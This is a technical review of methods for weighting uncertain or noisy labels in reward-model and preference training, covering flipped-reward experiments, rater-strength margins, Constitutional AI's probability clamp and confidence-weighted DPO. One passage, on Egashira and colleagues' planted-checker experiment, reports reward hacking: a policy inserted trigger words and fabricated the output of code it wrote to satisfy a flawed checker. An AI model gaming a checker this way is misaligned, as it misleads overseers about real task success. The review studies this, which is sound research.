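Discounting and correcting look like opposites, but the Kalman gain from the temperature example turns one into the other. Treat the corrected label, y/(2c − 1), as the sensor reading. It is right on average, with a noise variance of 0.56 at 90% confidence and 24 at 60%. The truth is +1 or −1 with even odds, so the learner starts with a variance of 1. The gains are then

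$$K_{0.9} = \frac{1}{1+0.5625} = 0.64 \qquad\qquad K_{0.6} = \frac{1}{1+24} = 0.04$$

Multiplying each corrected label by its gain gives 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8 and 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, which are the discounting weights. Discounting a label therefore gives the same result as correcting it for bias and then shrinking it for noise.

The shrinkage depends on the amount of evidence. Averaging 100 independent 60% labels on the same point cuts the noise variance from 24 to 0.24 and raises the gain to 0.81, so we should trust the batch of doubtful labels more than a single sure one. A weight computed from one label at a time doesn't account for this.

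### One lesson or two regions

Suppose 100 sure labels (90% likely to be right) and 100 doubtful ones (60%) all bear on one question, such as whether users want the answer before the caveats. The sign of the labels' weighted sum decides the question, and a good weighting makes the expected sum large relative to its standard deviation. That ratio is 8.7 with equal weights, 13.1 with discounting, 4.0 with correcting, and 13.5 with the best possible weights. Discounting clearly helps here, but dropping the doubtful labels gives 13.3, so abstention would do just as well.

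Now suppose that the doubtful labels are all about tenancy law and the sure ones are all about arithmetic. The policy learns nothing about tenancy from the sure labels. If the 100 doubtful labels bear on one point and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time, even though no single label is more than 60% likely to be right. Because the wrong labels cancel most of the right ones, unweighted training already moves the policy only a fifth as far per doubtful label as it would if every label were right. A weight of 0.2 reduces that to 0.04, compared with 0.64 for the sure labels, a ratio of 16 to 1. Unless Adam restores the step size, the policy learns much less about tenancy in a run of fixed length, though it learns nothing false.

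Feedback can be least reliable on the hardest problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge working without reference answers wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Weighting feedback by reliability would then reduce training most on the problems where the policy has the most left to learn.

### The case for pushing harder

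Some researchers hold that uncertain cases should count for more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, complain that existing methods treat ambiguous preferences as unreliable samples when they could be chances to learn. Their method trains a reward model and gives each example a starting weight of

$$w = e^{\,u - \gamma q}$$

The term u is the variance of the reward model's predictions over several runs, with different parts of the network switched off each time. The term q is the distance between the human rating and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions, and γ sets how much q matters. An example gains weight when the model is unsure about it and loses weight when the human rating contradicts the model's predictions.

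Both terms have counterparts in the Kalman gain. The variance u measures the learner's uncertainty, like σ², and a higher u justifies a larger update. The disagreement q is a rough stand-in for the label's unreliability, like r². Dividing by the range of the predictions makes q smaller, so it reduces the weight less where the model is uncertain. If γ = 1 and a rating lies 0.4 above the average prediction, the disagreement term multiplies the weight by 0.61 when the predictions range over 0.8, but by 0.02 when they range over only 0.1.

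So *DORM* is consistent with the view that unreliable labels deserve less influence. If a learner is at 50% on some question, a 60% verdict moves its belief by 10 points. If the learner is already at 95%, an agreeing 90% verdict moves its belief by about 4 points. The doubtful label changes the learner's belief more because the learner knew less to begin with, as with the poor sensor in the temperature example.

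Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 examples. It scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, which is about the same as a rival that used at least ten times as much data. That score can't be credited to the formula alone, because a second stage of training adjusted all the weights to improve results on a separate validation set.

### Training on flipped rewards

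If label noise already shrinks the average update, a policy trained on noisy labels without any weights should still learn, only more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this in *Rate or Fate?* for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They describe a checker by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When the two error rates are equal, J is 2c − 1. In their model of training, accuracy rises toward 100% when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and falls steadily when J is negative. As long as J stays positive, more noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy.

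A single number for overall confidence does not show which way a judge errs, and that can affect training. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments reached 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected right answers and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

The most striking support for leaving noise alone comes from an older experiment. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them. With 40% flipped, which amounts to the rental rater's 60% confidence on every question, the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the reward carried no information and training failed.

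This tolerance depends partly on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. When Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, its accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining. Even a poor reward might be enough if the model already had most of the ability and training only had to bring it out. The result may not carry over to tasks where the policy must learn from the overseer what a good answer is.

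Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a more careful version on short Python problems, with three to six runs per setting for Qwen3 8B. They flipped either all or none of the test results in each group of answers, so each group's GRPO advantages were either exactly reversed or unchanged. At flip rate p, the expected advantage is therefore (1 − 2p) times the clean one, which is the 2c − 1 rule again. The mean score stayed within 1 point of the clean 0.890 at flip rates up to 20% and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. At 40%, where Lv and colleagues had found a loss of only about 4 points, it dropped substantially. The test set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly 3 points.

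The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped individual answers or individual test results at a rate of 10%, the best scores fell by three to five points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes. If all eight answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so there is no update. But flipping one answer gives it an advantage of about −2.6, and at a 10% rate, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip. Lv and colleagues had assumed that flips to single outputs would hardly matter, and did not test them.

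Two results are evidence that noisy rewards do more than slow training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that injected noise lowered the accuracy of two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, and that the gap persisted even with much more computation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a KL penalty, noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse final policy however long training runs, because noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty.

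By their formula, if the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, training with a penalty coefficient of 1 settles at 68% correct with clean rewards and 45% when a fifth of the rewards are flipped. With a coefficient of 0.25, the figures are almost 100% and 99%. Under a strong penalty, then, flipped rewards already lower accuracy, and a developer who also discounts doubtful rewards lowers it further. The remedy is to correct the rewards. When El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models and corrected for them, accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

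These experiments show that random noise does limited damage even without weighting, at least up to a flip rate of about 20% or 30% and with a capable model. That weakens the case for discounting as a defence against noise. But each experiment applied one flip rate throughout, so none compared sure labels with doubtful ones in the same run. They therefore give little evidence about how much a developer would gain by telling the 90% labels from the 60% ones.

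### Errors that repeat

All three weighting rules assume that errors are independent. Suppose a judge scores long answers 0.3 too high, and each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the average of n scores is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

This is 0.44 for 10 scores, 0.32 for 100 and 0.30 for 10,000. The noise has gone and the bias is all still there.

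The same thing happens with verdicts. A judge can be 60% accurate because it errs at random on 40% of its verdicts, or because it is always right about six kinds of question in ten and always wrong about the other four. With 100 labels per kind, training on the judge with random errors gets about 97% of the kinds right. Training on the other judge gets only 60% right, however many labels there are. Its J is 0.2 overall but −1 on the kinds it misjudges, so the policy learns the wrong answers there. Giving every label a weight of 0.2 makes the policy learn those wrong answers more slowly, and dividing by 0.2 makes it learn them faster.

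Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for decimal sums. In one run it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". In the "Certainly" run, the policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then usually did the sum correctly. In the "python" run, it included the word by writing code it couldn't run and making up the output. Average error rates did not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start.

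Repeating errors are often milder than this. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer written in English, it only delayed training, as one model switched to Chinese. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined natural gaps in weak sets of software tests and found that training did not amplify the errors on average, though they were concentrated on particular, predictable tasks. The harm seems to depend on whether the policy can produce the trigger at will and whether doing so interferes with the real task.

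Noise correction can fail even when the policy has nothing to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A standard correction didn't help even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, which don't identify the questions with wrong answers.

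Removing a judge's bias requires enough information from outside the judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not generally correct the AI's bias. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs, where people would pick it in 55%. Adding 500 human labels to 10,000 AI labels lowers the overall rate only to 64.5%. Xia and colleagues have the AI judge label the human-labelled pairs too, measure the difference between the two sets of labels, and subtract it from the training loss. In this example, the estimated bias from the 500 pairs would be about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4 points if the judge and the people disagreed on 30% of them.

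## Did using human raters' certainty improve reward models?

The noise experiments did not show what a developer gains by telling sure labels from doubtful ones. Graded ratings from people can help answer this, and developers have tried several ways of using them since 2023. Most report gains, usually small, but it is often hard to tell how much of a gain came from knowing which labels were doubtful.

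### The margin in Llama 2

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. Raters picked one of two answers and graded the choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The last grade covers both tiny differences and uncertain judgments, so the scale mixes preference strength with confidence. The grades were still a good guide to reliability. On held-out safety pairs, Meta's safety reward model agreed with the raters 94.3% of the time when the grade was "significantly better", but only 55.3% of the time when it was "negligibly better / unsure".

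Meta used the grades to set a margin m, which the loss subtracts from the reward gap:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

In the larger of the two versions that Meta tried, the margin m was 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. When the two responses have equal rewards, the gradient on the gap between them has size 0.95 for a top-grade pair and 0.50 for an unsure pair. When the preferred response's reward is 3 higher, the sizes are 0.50 and 0.05. The margin therefore adds training on strong preferences and treats unsure pairs as the ordinary loss does, so unsure pairs lose influence only relative to the others.

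| Accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was about half a point, and the largest part of it came from pairs that the reward model already ranked most accurately. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so the sampling error on each average is at least about 0.4 points, and a half-point gain is near the limit of what such a test can detect.

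The margin also had the side effect of pushing the reward model's scores towards the extremes. The scores split into two clusters, and the larger margin moved them further apart. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. If the KL penalty stays the same, wider reward gaps let the policy move further from its starting point, so a developer who adds a margin may unintentionally weaken the penalty's effect.

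Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3's reward model training in 2024 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. Independent errors cancel out with more labels, so it makes sense that the raters' certainty grades would add less information.

As Llama 2's chat model improved, both answers in a pair tended to be good, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" grades rose sharply from batch to batch. Any scheme that discounts such doubtful labels would therefore make less and less use of the newest data.

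### Multiplying the loss by strength

The nearest thing to a test of confidence weighting with human raters comes from Nvidia. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to judge each pair on a scale from "slightly better" (1) to "much better" (3), with no option for a tie. They compared the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, Meta's margin, and a new scaled loss that multiplies the whole loss by the strength m:

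$$-m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

A "much better" pair then produces a gradient three times as large as a "slightly better" pair with the same reward gap, as if it appeared three times in the dataset. If preference strength is a proxy for confidence, this is confidence weighting with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with each loss, either from scratch or starting from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. They tested the reward models on RewardBench. They also trained policies with the DPO version of each loss and tested them on Arena Hard, where an AI judge scores responses to difficult user requests.

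| Loss | Reward model from scratch | Reward model after helpfulness ratings | DPO policy on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The scaled loss gave the best reward model in both settings, beating the ordinary loss by about a point. But the researchers chose each model's learning rate and checkpoint partly by its RewardBench score, so some of that gain may be luck. The policies were indistinguishable on Arena Hard, where the confidence intervals were roughly three points either way.

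Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is more robust to annotation errors. Raters seldom pick the wrong answer when one is much better, so most errors should be among the slight preferences, which have the smallest weight. They also argue that the margin loss heavily penalises a correct ranking for not being decisive enough, which could even move the model away from that ranking. For example, if the reward model correctly prefers A by a gap of 1 and the raters called A "much better", the margin loss is 2.13, against 0.94 for the scaled loss. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure where the raters' errors were.

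Before the comparison, the researchers dropped the most doubtful pairs. These were the 10% on which even the three closest ratings differed by more than two points, and another 22% whose average rating rounded to zero. Dropping pairs is a form of abstention, and it seems to have mattered about as much as the weighting. When the researchers put back the pairs with widely differing ratings, the best reward model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. So the experiment shows that weighting can help after abstention has removed the most doubtful pairs, but not whether giving those pairs a small weight would have been better than dropping them.

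### When the doubtful label is wrong

Few datasets have several ratings for each pair, and collecting enough ratings is expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that if people are evenly split on a pair, measuring the split to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 votes. Some researchers therefore use reward models to estimate which labels are doubtful.

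In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, each in a different random order. They measured the strength of each preference as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, averaged across the ten models. For about a quarter of the training pairs this average was negative. On average, the models scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the rater's label for that pair.

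To check these strengths, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those with strengths near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. If we treat these rates as confidences, the 2p − 1 rule gives weights of 0.91, 0.09 and −0.67. GPT-4's judgments suggest that most of the weakest labels are wrong, so it would be best to reverse them.

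Training reward models on separate slices of the data led to the same conclusion. Models trained only on the weakest fifth did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Once the researchers flipped the labels in the weakest fifth, models could learn from them. Giving those labels a small positive weight instead would have reduced the harm but lost the information they contained.

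Soft labels unexpectedly helped on the strongest tenth of the pairs. On these pairs, the ordinary loss quickly fell to almost nothing, and the reward model picked up superficial patterns. Softening the labels kept the loss from collapsing and improved accuracy, and this worked well with an *adaptive margin* set by each pair's estimated strength. The benefit here came from keeping the model from becoming too sure of easy examples and had little to do with raters' doubt.

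The researchers then used the reward models to train policies without a KL penalty. With the ordinary loss or the adaptive margin alone, the policy's KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training. When they also flipped or softened the suspect labels, it rose steadily. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement in helpfulness was smaller. The margin widened reward gaps based on preference strength, but did not by itself protect the policy from bad labels.

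Lin and colleagues tried a simpler method, dropping pairs with small reward gaps, and report better policies despite the smaller dataset. Across 12 repeated judgments, GPT-4's accuracy against the human labels was below 50% in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps and 83% in the fifth with the largest, which supports the idea that small gaps mark doubtful pairs. But they sorted pairs by the size of the gap, regardless of which answer the reward model favoured. Their filter therefore keeps a pair even if the reward model scored the rejected answer far higher, whereas *Secrets of RLHF* would flip its label.

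### Learning the scale from data

All these methods rest on numbers that someone chose. Nothing in the raters' grades says that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". In March 2026, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced the hand-set numbers with *ordinal regression*, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model learns thresholds that divide the reward gap into intervals, one for each grade, at the same time as it learns the rewards. The probability of a grade with lower threshold a and upper threshold b is

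$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - g) - \sigma(a - g)$$

where g is the reward gap. For every grade except the two extremes, this probability peaks at the midpoint of the interval. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, the label pushes the gap towards 1.0 and pulls it back if it goes further. A mild preference thus acts like a soft label with a learned stopping point, while "much better" still has none.

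Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets. The table gives average RewardBench scores for the version in which the thresholds for preferring A mirror those for preferring B.

| Dataset and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
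| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds average 78.5, scaled losses 76.8, margins 75.4 and soft labels 73.8. But learned thresholds come first in only three of the six rows, and soft labels go from worst with one base model to best with another. A developer couldn't safely pick a method from any one row. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on HelpSteer2-Preference's results, which come from a single base model.

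The case against ignoring strength altogether looks firmer. A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench with the ordinary loss and 282 with learned thresholds. The average reward gap on its errors also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of the drop in gap size may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the method penalises large thresholds and rewards have no fixed unit. The method was also robust to differences in how raters use the scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one grade, the score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6.

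Thresholds still put strength and certainty on one scale. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September, separate them. Each pair has a margin m set by the strength grade, and each prompt has a scale q for how noisy its comparisons seem to be:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{g - m}{q}\right)$$

The strength sets the margin, which is how large the gap should be, and q sets how hard the loss pushes the gap towards it. When the gap equals the margin, the push is 1/(2q). The method keeps q between ½ and 2, so at that point the loss pushes at most four times as hard for the cleanest prompts as for the noisiest.

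The researchers set the scale using auxiliary policies, not the raters' own doubt. They trained five of these policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far each policy's gaps fell short of or exceeded the margins on the remaining prompts. They then trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that q may reflect uncertain raters, a hard task, an unclear request, or the auxiliary policies' mistakes.

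Their best version also divides each answer's reward by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat ordinary DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65.3% on another 800. A separate reward model judged the comparisons. With q fixed at 1 for every prompt, it won 62.0% and 56.6%, so the learned scale added 6 to 9 percentage points. Without the length adjustment, the learned scale added only about 1 point over a fixed margin on the same model, but 5 to 8 points on a smaller one. All these results come from one random seed.

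The same paper tests whether the strength of raters' preferences predicts their reliability. In HelpSteer3, the researchers set aside one rater's vote on a pair and looked at cases where the others all chose the same answer. The remaining rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 votes when it was higher. Data cleaning may partly explain the perfect agreement. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter as HelpSteer2, which removed pairs whose ratings were too widely spread, the data could not include a pair where two raters said "better" and a third chose the other answer.

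### Estimating who is reliable

RE-PO, the voting method of Cao and colleagues, infers how reliable each rater is from their votes, so it works on datasets without strength grades. It uses *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be right and using those estimates to update the policy and the raters' reliability.

The 7.0-point gain mentioned earlier came from data with no record of who gave which label, so RE-PO had to treat all the labels as one rater's. The more relevant test used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human raters. RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% with a Llama 3 model, and from 28.8% to 31.8% with a Mistral model. It estimated that most raters were reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority.

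These are some of the larger policy gains in this literature, but they depend on tuning. On the data without identities, RE-PO raised Mistral's win rate with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% when every label started with a reliability of 0.9. When labels started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate rose to between 30.9% and 31.4%, less than half the gain. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount and needs no estimate of reliability, beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of base model and training loss.

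RGPO, introduced by Huang, Zong and colleagues in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026), also estimates raters' reliability and infers a true label for each pair. It then adjusts the training objective so that pairs count for more when raters agree more strongly. Huang and colleagues weight pairs this way because, they say, ordinary DPO overfits to inconsistent labels. They report that RGPO outperforms widely used baselines.

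### When the raters are not mistaken

Both methods assume that each pair has a right answer and that a dissenting rater has probably missed it. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which shares three authors with HelpSteer2-Preference, disputes this. It examined why raters disagreed and traced most cases to causes such as underspecified requests and differences in taste over style. Neither label is noise if one rater likes a blunt answer about a rental contract and another likes a gentle one.

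Estimating raters' reliability can turn a majority into a near-consensus. Suppose 60 raters always prefer blunt answers and 40 always prefer gentle ones. They compare only blunt answers with gentle ones, and RE-PO starts every rater at a reliability of 0.9. If the model initially predicts a 60% preference for blunt answers and fits its soft labels fully in each round, its prediction rises to 62%, 66%, 72%, 82%, 94% and then above 99%. By the fifth round, the estimated reliability of the 40 raters is 14%, so the method counts their votes for gentle answers as evidence for blunt ones.

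Real raters judge many kinds of questions, which limits the damage. If the 40 raters agreed with everyone else often enough to keep a reliability of 0.9, the prediction would settle at 62.5%. The risk is greatest for people whose tastes differ from the majority's on much of what they rate.

Weighting by consensus instead leaves the 60/40 split alone but trains less on every question where raters are split like this. The policy's tone then depends more on its starting point and on what it learns from undisputed pairs. Ordinary training doesn't reliably protect the minority's preference either, because with a weak KL penalty, an accurate 60/40 reward can produce a policy that writes the blunt answer almost every time.

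Distributional methods record how much raters disagree. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, for example a mean and a variance, instead of one score. A wrong sum gets a low score with little spread, and a blunt answer gets a middling score with a wide spread. A developer can then have the policy ask which tone the user wants, or adapt to each user. These methods need to train on disputed pairs at full weight, because the model learns the spread from them. They don't determine what the policy should do when it has to give everyone the same answer. If it maximises the mean, it may well go back to the majority's choice.

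Benchmarks with one correct answer per pair can't measure whether this approach achieves its purpose. Khorasani and colleagues' baselines included a version of MixDPO, which replaces DPO's single β with a distribution. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it didn't improve on ordinary DPO, winning 50.0% and 48.1% of comparisons. But the judge was a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so these win rates can't measure how well a policy suits the people in the minority.

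## Can AI raters working from written principles supply a usable confidence?

An AI rater given a written principle that tells it what to look for can attach a probability to every verdict with almost no extra computation. Developers would then not need to collect repeat votes, as they do to measure doubt among people. Whether the probabilities are worth training on depends on how the rater produces them. In an early system, they caused problems when the rater began to reason before answering.

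### The clamp in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chat model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They gave a feedback model a conversation, two possible replies and a principle, such as choosing the reply a wise and polite person would give, and had it answer (A) or (B). Its probabilities for the two letters, rescaled to add up to 1, served as a soft label. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used that reward model to train the chat model.

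Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and they found reasonable calibration on their own test comparisons. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust. Similar pairs could then get different verdicts under different principles, so the data reflected some uncertainty about which principle to apply.

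Letting the feedback model reason first made it more accurate, but the reasoning usually decided the verdict in advance and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

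| Rater's probability for A | Reward gap without clamping | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The table gives the reward gap at which each label stops changing the rewards. With the tighter clamp, no label can widen the gap past 0.41, and a 61% verdict has the same effect as a 99% one. Because reasoning had already driven most probabilities to the extremes, the clamp must have turned most labels into either 40% or 60%, which shows which reply won but almost nothing about how sure the rater was. The improvement therefore came from shrinking the reward gaps, and distinguishing sure verdicts from doubtful ones contributed little. With the KL penalty unchanged, cutting a gap from 4.6 to 0.41 has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty 11 times stronger.

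Smaller gaps may also explain part of the advantage of soft labels without reasoning. To test this, the researchers would have needed to compare them with hard labels softened by one fixed amount. They judged all these variants qualitatively and gave no scores. A developer who wants both reasoning and a meaningful probability can sample the reasoning several times and average the results. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging five samples when they tested the feedback model, but this takes about five times as much computation per label.

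*Constitutional AI* describes a research system from 2022, so its clamp says little about how Anthropic trains its models today.

### Soft labels with numbers attached

RLAIF, work on AI feedback by Lee and colleagues (2023), also took soft labels from a rater's token probabilities. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* did the same with PaLM 2-L as the rater, and measured the labels' effect on the policy. On harmlessness, the policy trained with DPO on hard labels won 75.4% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L, and the one trained on soft labels won 75.0%. On helpfulness, hard labels won 86.2% and soft labels 83.3%. Soft labels therefore did not bring the large benefit seen in *Constitutional AI*. One possible reason is that DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps moving towards responses the reward model scores too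 highly.

GDPO, which puts the factor 2p − 1 inside the sigmoid, did better than both, at 77.7% and 88.9%. It worked best with β at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO, because the confidence factor lowers the effective β. A developer who adds such a factor without retuning β therefore changes the effective β as well.

The same paper reports a test of whether doubtful pairs are worth keeping. The researchers removed the pairs with a confidence of roughly 80% or more from their dataset of everyday plans, which cut it from about 60,000 pairs to about 30,000. This did not lower either policy's win rate against GPT-4's plans. The GDPO policy stayed at 72.4%, and the hard-label policy rose from 66.2% to 67.6%. But PaLM 2-L was again the judge, so a doubtful label was still a good guide to which plan the judge would prefer.

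### Weighting the verdicts of a small rater

Afzali and colleagues found the opposite with a far weaker rater: the pairs with the highest confidence were the most useful. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), uses a language model with 125 million or 500 million parameters as the rater. The rater has no written principles and learns instead from human comparisons, usually 30% of a dataset, then labels the other 70% for a larger policy. Each pair's weight is again 2p − 1, where p is σ(s₁ − s₂), and s₁ and s₂ are the rater's scores for its preferred answer and the other one. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated, but the formula only guarantees that it lies between 0 and 1.

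The researchers tested CW-PO with DPO, IPO and robust DPO on three datasets: HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback (general instructions) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). A separate reward model scored each policy's answers from before and after preference training. The table shows how often the trained policy's answer scored higher, averaged over the three datasets.

| Policy and loss | Human labels | Small rater, unweighted | Small rater, weighted |
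|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Weighted labels beat both alternatives in every row, by a little over 3 points on average. In a separate test, the policies trained on human labels used the whole dataset, while the weighted method still used human labels only for the rater's 30%. The weighted method did better in seven of eight comparisons.

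The unweighted column is a poor control, though, because the last two columns differ in label quality as well as in the weights. The unweighted column comes from an earlier method that trains the small rater as a text generator and infers its preferences from the probability it assigns to each answer. On HH-RLHF, raters trained that way matched the human labels on about 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while Afzali and colleagues' raters matched them on about 63–64%.

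Better evidence for the weights comes from tests that changed only the formula. With Qwen models, weighting by 2p − 1 gave an average of 72.7% across HH-RLHF and its two halves. Weighting by p, which still gives a pair half weight when p = 0.5, gave 69.4%. The 3.3-point difference suggests that giving doubtful pairs almost no weight helped.

The AI rater disagreed with people on about a third of pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels scored better than the one trained on people's own labels. The AI rater may have averaged out quirks of individual raters. The scoring may also have favoured it. Before preference training, each policy was fine-tuned on the answers its labels preferred, so policies with different labels began preference training at different starting points. A policy that starts out worse is easier to improve on, and nobody compared the finished policies directly. Every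 result also comes from a single run.

Confident pairs may just be easy ones. A model with 125 million parameters is probably most confident when one answer is rude or off topic, and weighting by its confidence concentrates training on such cases. A policy can beat an earlier version of itself by learning to avoid obvious faults, and the scores do not show how it handles close calls. The gains over the earlier method were also smaller for larger policies. On HH-RLHF, weighting scored 10 points higher than that method with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy and slightly lower with the 14-billion one, although larger policies had less room to improve.

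### Weights against a cutoff

Afzali and colleagues also tried abstention, keeping only the pairs with the highest confidence.

| Policy and data | Surest 30% only | Surest 40% only | All pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 72.3% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.1% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 67.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 70.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
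| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.7% | 60.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 71.3% | 70.4% | 75.2% |

Weighting did better in every comparison, but apart from one 10.6-point difference, its lead over the better cutoff averaged only about 2 points. All models trained for five passes over their data, so the filtered runs had less than half as many updates as the weighted ones. The best-supported practical advantage of weighting is that it avoids having to choose a cutoff, since the best one varied between datasets.

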